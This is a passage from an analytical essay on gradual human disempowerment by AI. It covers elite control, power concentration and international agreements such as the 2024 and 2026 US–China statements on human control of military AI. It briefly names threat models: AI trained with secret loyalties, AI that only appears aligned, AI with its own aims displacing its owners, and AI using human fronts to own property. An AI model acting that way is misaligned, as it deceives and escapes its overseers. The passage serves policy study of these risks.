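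### Would the people at the top keep control?

The critic who favoured handing decisions to aligned AI has a strong objection here. If AI systems do what their owners want, the owners can use their wealth, their official positions and the AI's honest advice to keep their power. Ordinary people may lose theirs, but that is power concentration. The critic guesses that outcomes in which *everyone* loses power despite well-aligned AI are about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a rough personal estimate, made after a few days with the paper.

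The objection is stronger with a single developer. In a competitive world, the critic had to explain why presidents and chief executives who saw the danger wouldn't agree to stop. The best answer the critic could find was that there would be hundreds of them, many would distrust each other, and some would have adopted ideologies that denied the problem. A single developer's board would still have to want to stop, but it wouldn't need anyone else's agreement.

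A co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment" replied that even the most powerful individuals direct their institutions much less than people imagine. Chief executives and prime ministers get money, status and some real power, and in exchange they serve the organisation, which the co-author called "the local god". Most of this bargain is unconscious, and the leader sincerely believes in whatever keeps the organisation growing. The co-author added that organisations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. If those organisations serve people less well than they appear to, then AI that faithfully serves the organisations will leave people out, possibly including the organisations' own leaders.

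This reply doesn't require rival firms or states, because a chief executive who defies the company can lose the job to a colleague who doesn't. But it depends on staff, boards and colleagues who can refuse, and AI may replace them. Hadshar argues that a coup, an invasion or a company the size of Amazon has always needed many people's cooperation, and that a small group with loyal AI wouldn't need it. A leader whose staff is entirely AI could be less constrained by the institution than any previous leader.

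The outcome depends largely on whom the AI obeys. If the dominant developer's AI follows the chief executive, the critic is probably right, and a person or a small group stays in charge. If it follows a written mission and a set of procedures, it might refuse the chief executive too. That could protect the public from a tyrant, but it could also leave nobody able to stop the organisation if its mission turns out to be harmful or too vague to cover the situation. The co-author doubted that anyone seriously tries to align current AI systems to individual people.

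The sceptic again replies that shareholders and board members would ask an AI whether a change would leave them powerless. This seems plausible for a single dramatic change, but a board that approves many small changes may never think to ask.

On 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud compared the owners of AI to kings who became figureheads. He said the owners could end up as the "useless head of state of this giant machine economy" that they don't understand.

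The history of monarchy suggests that a ruler without rivals would face less pressure to give up power but could still lose it. English kings gave up power to Parliament largely because they needed taxes, often to pay for wars. A ruler without rivals, whose machines produced the revenue, would not have to make that bargain. Other monarchs lost power by delegating it. The last Merovingian kings of the Franks left government to an official called the mayor of the palace, and in 751 the mayor Pepin deposed the king and took the throne. War helped the mayors rise because they led the armies, but the kings' dependence on them would have been dangerous in peacetime too.

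Pepin wanted to be king, so his case, like that of the English aristocrats, applies to AI only if the AI has aims of its own, another human gains control of it, or comprehension loss affects the owners themselves. In that last case, the owners would keep every formal power but use it to approve what the AI proposed.

| How the people at the top might lose control | Does it need rival firms or states? | What it needs with a single developer |
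|---|---|---|
| They see the danger but can't agree to stop | Yes | Does not apply, unless the board is deeply divided |
| They accept a series of risky AI successors in order to win | Mostly | Impatience, or fear of a newcomer |
| They come to serve the institution | No | AI that obeys the institution and not its leaders |
| They become figureheads | Only partly | An AI or a human official with other aims, or owners who no longer understand |
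| They stop hearing the truth | Only partly | Advisers, human or AI, who prefer to please |

The critic takes one other possibility seriously, that AI doesn't seek power but stays somewhat misaligned. The critic doubts this would last. Either the systems are aligned well enough to help with alignment research, in which case millions of them should soon make their successors better, or they are so badly aligned that the danger is an ordinary AI takeover. A monopoly would give this research more time, but it would also mean that every system was built with the same methods. If those methods had a flaw that made AI only look aligned, there would be no competitor's system to expose it.

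### The danger from the few

A monopoly would have no rivals, which would remove much of the pressure that might disempower its owners, but those owners would have power over everyone else. Hadshar described to Qureshi three ways such power could grow. Someone could seize it, for example a chief executive who trains secret loyalties into AI systems that the government later installs. It could come from wealth, because an owner of AI can turn money into more AI workers almost instantly, without recruiting or persuading anybody. Or people could become too confused about events to resist. She expects the three to reinforce each other.

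She doesn't expect rulers in a country like the United States to abolish elections. In her illustration, party insiders choose the candidates with the help of biased AI from large technology companies. The candidates compete to offer the most generous payments to voters, who no longer have jobs. People accept this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and what the public hears, and votes affect only the matters the oligarchs leave open.

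Hadshar thinks the strongest objection to her view is that almost everyone would lose from this, including many who are now powerful, so they ought to prevent it. She replies that they may not have time, may be busy with wars and unemployment, or may not be able to tell ordinary corruption from a permanent change. Some members of the elite would also become rich enough not to care. A monopoly might give people more time to act, but it would also have more to buy them off with.

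The few might also stay in power much longer than earlier tyrants did. Qureshi raised the cases of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, both of which fell. But Nazi Germany fell because other states defeated it, and a ruler without rivals would have no enemy to defeat it. One commenter on the gradual disempowerment argument imagined one to three people in charge, kept alive indefinitely by AI medicine, fixing their values in place and becoming more corrupt over time. The commenter took some comfort that ordinary people might at least survive for a few decades.

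Some protections would still work against a monopoly. Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, not only the executive, to have the best AI. She also wants AI companies to disclose what their systems can do and what deals they make. Audits could search AI systems for secret loyalties, but she warns that this might only change which group seizes power. All of these measures need somebody strong enough to impose them on the developer, and imposing them would be much easier before it became dominant.

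In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether decent values could compete in the long run with values that aim only at expansion. Someone who fears they couldn't has a reason to want competition to end, but whoever ended it might rule as a dictator. Hadshar is wary of a "Manhattan Project" for AI, and of international bodies that would centralise all development in one institution. She and the philosopher Will MacAskill prefer something like Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global satellite network. Under their proposal, an international body would govern AI but contract the work out to several competing developers.

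## What would international coordination change?

An international agreement would leave several states and developers in place and hold them all to the same limits, so it would be less likely than a single dominant developer to put everyone under the control of the same few people. Whether it would keep people in control depends on its terms. Governments could agree to stop building stronger AI, keep AI out of certain uses, require people to make certain decisions, or share the income from AI.

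### Which drivers would each agreement stop?

| Agreement | Rivalry | Convenience | Comprehension loss | Loss of leverage | Cultural drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt to stronger AI | Ends the race to build AI, but not competition to use it | Continues | Slows, though skills still fade | Slows | Continues, with more time for norms to form |
| Limits on where AI may be used | Ends as a reason to delegate in those areas | Ends there, if people obey | Largely prevented there | Jobs there keep some leverage | Continues, unless the limits cover media and companions |
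| Duty to keep people in certain decisions | Weakens, if the duty sets a minimum of care | Continues, because people can approve without thinking | Continues, unless the deciders keep practising | People keep the power to refuse | Continues |
| Sharing of AI income | Weakens, because winning brings in less | Continues | Continues | Income replaces wages, but not the power to strike | Continues |

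A halt would stop developers from racing. The disadvantages of human control would also grow more slowly, because machines would no longer get much faster and better every few months, and people could learn the faults of a system that stayed the same. But people could still delegate more to existing models. Suppose today's models could make 60% of a ministry's routine decisions well enough to satisfy its managers, and the ministry has so far handed over 15%. After a complete halt, its officials could still quadruple that share without anyone training another model. The Spanish police usually accepted the risk scores of software far cruder than any chatbot.

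Limits on use are the only one of the four measures that would directly stop officials from delegating decisions to AI for convenience. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI's autonomy in key areas, its ownership of assets and its participation in markets. Unofficial use would be hard to stop, since a judge whose court bans AI drafting could still describe the case to a chatbot at home.

If people must be kept in certain decisions, AI can do the preparation but a person has to make the decision. A soldier who must approve each strike can refuse, so rulers would still need the soldier's consent. But an official who must decide 480 cases in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, and will probably accept whatever the software recommends. If an agreement required ten minutes per case, the same work would need ten officials. Each government would then pay nine extra salaries for more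 careful review that it might not value, even though no foreign rival could gain by skipping it.

Sharing AI income would make winning the race less profitable. Suppose two countries together earn $10 trillion a year from AI, and the leader takes $6 trillion of it. If each puts half of its AI income into a pool and they split the pool evenly, the leader ends up with $5.5 trillion and the other with $4.5 trillion, so the lead is worth $1 trillion a year instead of $2 trillion. The military value of being ahead would stay the same.

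A share of AI income would also make people depend on the state, and might give them little say in how the money is used. A co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment" gives the example of Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from medieval customs collectors whose king had a large say in what they took and could spend it. The office still collects in the king's name, but the king no longer has much say. Citizens could likewise end up with little say over AI income that is nominally theirs.

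### The promise about nuclear weapons

The clearest precedent for an international duty to keep people involved in a decision comes from Joe Biden and Xi Jinping's meeting in Lima in November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary of the meeting included the same point.

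The promise is narrow. Only two of the nine nuclear-armed states made it, and it appears in each side's account of a meeting, not in a treaty. It applies to the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not to the systems that warn of an attack, interpret the warning or recommend a response. The United States had already adopted a broader rule in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which kept a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as carrying it out.

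The value of human control depends on what information reaches the decision-maker. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, saw a satellite system report five incoming American missiles. He judged the report false because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and ground radar showed nothing. A leader with ten minutes and a single AI summary would also control the decision, as the 2024 promise requires, but would have no such grounds for doubt.

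Neither government has said how the other could check. Launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets, and a state could change its software the day after an inspection. Inspection software can also be rigged without looking suspicious. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote code for an imaginary nuclear inspection. The code had to look harmless to experts but confirm fake warheads as real, so that a state could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winner changed how many bytes the program analysed, which let a tiny amount of nuclear material pass as a bomb.

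Each side could instead show the other a physical step that no software can perform, such as two officers turning keys, or invite observers to an exercise. Either would reveal something about how the system works and how an enemy might disable it. For now, leaders would keep the promise mostly out of self-interest. They don't want a machine to start a nuclear war, and few would willingly give up the choice. A state that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack does have a motive to automate its retaliation, but otherwise automation offers little. The precedent shows that rivals can agree to keep people in charge when they give up almost nothing by doing so. It is much weaker evidence that they would do the same for a hospital, a tax office or a drone squadron, where machines may be much faster and cheaper.

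### Where governments stand at the end of 2026

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi went beyond that promise and agreed to hold talks about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries will also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. But the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

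The channel is still mostly a plan. In mid-November, neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments also planned to exchange advice on testing advanced models.

Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This covers far more than the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but the wording is weaker. The 2024 promise was about human control, whereas a general who signs an AI's plan without reading it is still involved. Neither side has explained how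 the understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and "major" has no public definition.

Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. In the same interview, he said American laboratories must keep their lead. That week, his government tightened China's access to advanced chips. The two governments have begun to agree on how to use AI in war, but they are still racing to build it.

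Trump's remarks leave room for more coordination. In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they would not put the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). An agreement that bound both countries would meet that condition. But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). That makes an agreement on how ministries and companies use AI at home look much less likely than one on weapons.

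### What researchers propose

Researchers mostly want to start by coordinating on AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a halt in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until developers could proceed safely. Verification is a large part of the plan because the parties don't trust each other. The proposal aims to prevent human extinction, war and misuse, and it deliberately preserves access to today's safe applications. The agreement could therefore achieve all its goals and have almost no effect on how much people rely on AI for convenience.

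*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes to continue development under joint control. An international organisation would gather most of the computing power for frontier AI in a few secure facilities and coordinate the work there. Its decision rules would at first be simplified ones modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries pooled those industries after the Second World War. The plan depends on tracking advanced chips, which is easier because few companies make them. It also relies on fear, because a state that expects a rival to dominate it may cripple the rival's AI projects. Rivalry would no longer force anyone to hurry, but ministries and firms would keep receiving better models, and each improvement would make human decisions look slower and worse by comparison. Concentrating computing power in a few facilities would also tempt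 anyone who wanted to rule.

Kulveit and colleagues come closest to proposing an agreement on how AI is used. They suggest a progressive tax on income from AI, rules that require human oversight of key decisions, and social norms that favour human influence. They accept that these measures depend on international coordination, since a country that adopted them alone would fall behind those that did not.

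### Could states reach and keep an agreement?

Tom Davidson, the critic who favoured handing decisions to aligned AI, makes the optimistic case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, and governments can regulate the companies. The leaders deal with each other repeatedly, so each can punish the others for cheating. If developers have solved alignment, truthful AI can also help the leaders strike a deal.

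A simple example shows how much repetition helps. Suppose two states gain 3 each in every year that both keep an agreement and 1 each when neither does, while a state that cheats alone gains 5 and its partner nothing. Each will abandon the agreement for good once it catches the other cheating. If cheating is always caught within a year, a cheat gains 5 once and 1 a year afterwards, compared with 3 a year for keeping the agreement. A state then does at least as well by keeping the agreement if it values next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. If the yearly chance of catching a cheat is *q*, the state must value next year's gains at least 1/(1 + *q*) times as much as this year's. When that chance is only 10%, the threshold is 91%, which may be too high for a leader with two years left in office.

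The calculation assumes that a state can always punish its rival's cheating the following year. But a state that secretly trained a far stronger model might gain a lead that left its rival unable to respond, so the threat of later punishment would not deter it. Repeated interaction protects limits on using AI better than limits on training it. A state that secretly automated its tax office would gain only a little each year, and its rival would have time to notice and respond.

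Cheating on limits on AI use is harder to notice than cheating on limits on development. Mowshowitz calls limiting deployment "a way harder problem" than pausing development. Only a few organisations have the specialised chips and electricity to train a frontier model, but anyone with an internet connection can use one, and every firm, ministry and person with a competitor has a reason to. Mowshowitz therefore thinks that limits on use would need much more intrusive rules than limits on development, as well as unprecedented coordination between states.

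He also doubts each specific remedy. An AI that may not own property could find a person to act as its front. Firms could disguise income from AI as income from people, because most people would be working under an AI's direction anyway. Human overseers would know that they could not make better decisions than the AI, and that they might lose their jobs if they slowed things down. This last worry is partly about rivalry, so an agreement that bound every country would weaken it, but the overseers would still know that the AI made better decisions.

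In trying to argue the opposite case, Davidson raises another obstacle that better AI might not remove. Suppose two countries want their AI systems to guarantee a deal. Each system would have to inspect the other's training data and code to check that nothing was hidden. Each country would refuse, because the inspector might report its secrets to the other side. Neither system could show that it was safe to let in until it had passed an inspection itself. Davidson also suspects that the strongest guarantees would require giving AI full military power, and expects leaders to hesitate to do that.

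Assadi discusses some lighter guarantees. States could deposit large sums of money with a third party and lose them if they broke the agreement, as the political scientist Jon Hovi and others have proposed for environmental treaties. They could also jointly build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce the terms whatever either side later wanted. The rigged inspection software is a reason to be wary of treaty bots. They would also take decisions about enforcement away from humans in order to keep humans in charge of some other decisions.

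States and communities sometimes solve such problems without a higher authority. Assadi's examples include the worldwide campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, so everybody got a turn at the best places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, since anyone who found another boat in their spot would know who had cheated and have good reason to object. An agreement to limit how much governments rely on AI would be harder to enforce this way, because few people would notice if a foreign ministry had stopped reading its own files.

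Strong coordination between states is one of Assadi's three ways to escape an unchosen future, along with world government and a strong advantage for defence. At least one of these conditions must hold, though none guarantees success. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance that no world government will form, a 70% chance that states won't coordinate strongly without one, and a 60% chance that defence won't have a strong advantage if there is neither. Multiplying these gives about 34%, so on Assadi's reasoning their estimate of an unchosen future must be at least that high. This assumes that competition always wins when all three conditions are missing. To feel very safe, a person would have to be nearly certain that at least one of them will hold.

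Davidson expects power to become more concentrated, which would make agreement easier because fewer people would have to consent. But an agreement among a few leaders may mostly protect those leaders from disempowerment.

### Would people demand it?

Governments might agree to limit AI because their citizens insisted. Petr Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that stories of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of public pressure. Kulveit and colleagues describe many loops in which one loss of influence causes another, but hardly any in which a loss makes people push back. People have often resisted new technology, from the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812 to the film and television writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The workers whom AI threatens now are often highly skilled,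 so they may organise better than the machine-breakers did.

Jedlička also draws on reactance theory, the idea in psychology that people try to regain a freedom they feel someone is taking away. People might therefore resist AI that directs or watches them. Others will grow attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for a living, and Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" as opposing political camps. A "social singularity" would occur if the expectation of very powerful AI provoked a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development before such AI arrived.

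This criticism is fair, and it makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely. But Jedlička doesn't claim that resistance would succeed. The Luddites lost, and a failed revolt can strengthen those in power for decades. Kulveit and colleagues would also expect resistance to weaken once rulers no longer need workers and soldiers. Reactance also occurs only when somebody seems to be taking away a freedom, and a person who asks a chatbot to write a difficult letter feels relieved. People are therefore most likely to resist job losses and surveillance, and least likely to resist AI that makes their lives easier.

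Jedlička thinks different institutions will lead the United States, China and the European Union along different paths, which makes a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely. These differences also make a uniform agreement harder to reach, because citizens' pressure would have to work in several very different countries at about the same time.

On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. This was a small test, but people will evidently organise against AI when they can see how it harms them, even when some of the richest companies in the world oppose them.

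Opponents of data centres complained about electricity bills and water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), not about losing influence over decisions. Refusing a data centre also doesn't reduce a town's use of AI, because the company can build elsewhere and residents can keep using chatbots. If enough places refused, computing power would become scarcer and AI development would slow, which resembles a mild halt. A better test of whether people would give up convenience to keep their influence would be a vote on a rule such as requiring a person to decide every benefit claim, even if claimants wait three weeks longer.

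### An agreement that everyone keeps

An agreement could also fail to prevent disempowerment even if nobody cheated. Suppose the United States and China stop training stronger models and require a general to approve every attack, and inspectors find no violation for twenty years. During those years, the tax offices in both countries let AI settle appeals because it is quick and most people are satisfied. Schools teach what AI can grade well. Generals still sign every order, but their staffs have shrunk and nobody around them can judge the alternatives, so they sign the plan the AI ranks first. By then, both countries have lost the people who could have run things differently, even though neither has gained an advantage over the other.

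Ordinary treaties would do little to limit how much a state delegates to AI. A state watches for hidden missiles because they could hit it, and it can deter cheating by threatening to build more of its own. If a neighbour's officials hand their welfare system to AI and forget how to run it, other countries don't suffer, so they have little reason to object. Retaliating in kind would also be absurd, because a state would have to delegate more of its own work to AI.

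Human rights treaties face the same difficulty, because a government that mistreats its own citizens rarely harms the other signatories. Such treaties work mainly where citizens, courts and campaigners use them against their own government. An agreement on delegation to AI would depend on the same groups, and they would have to act while their government still needed something from them.
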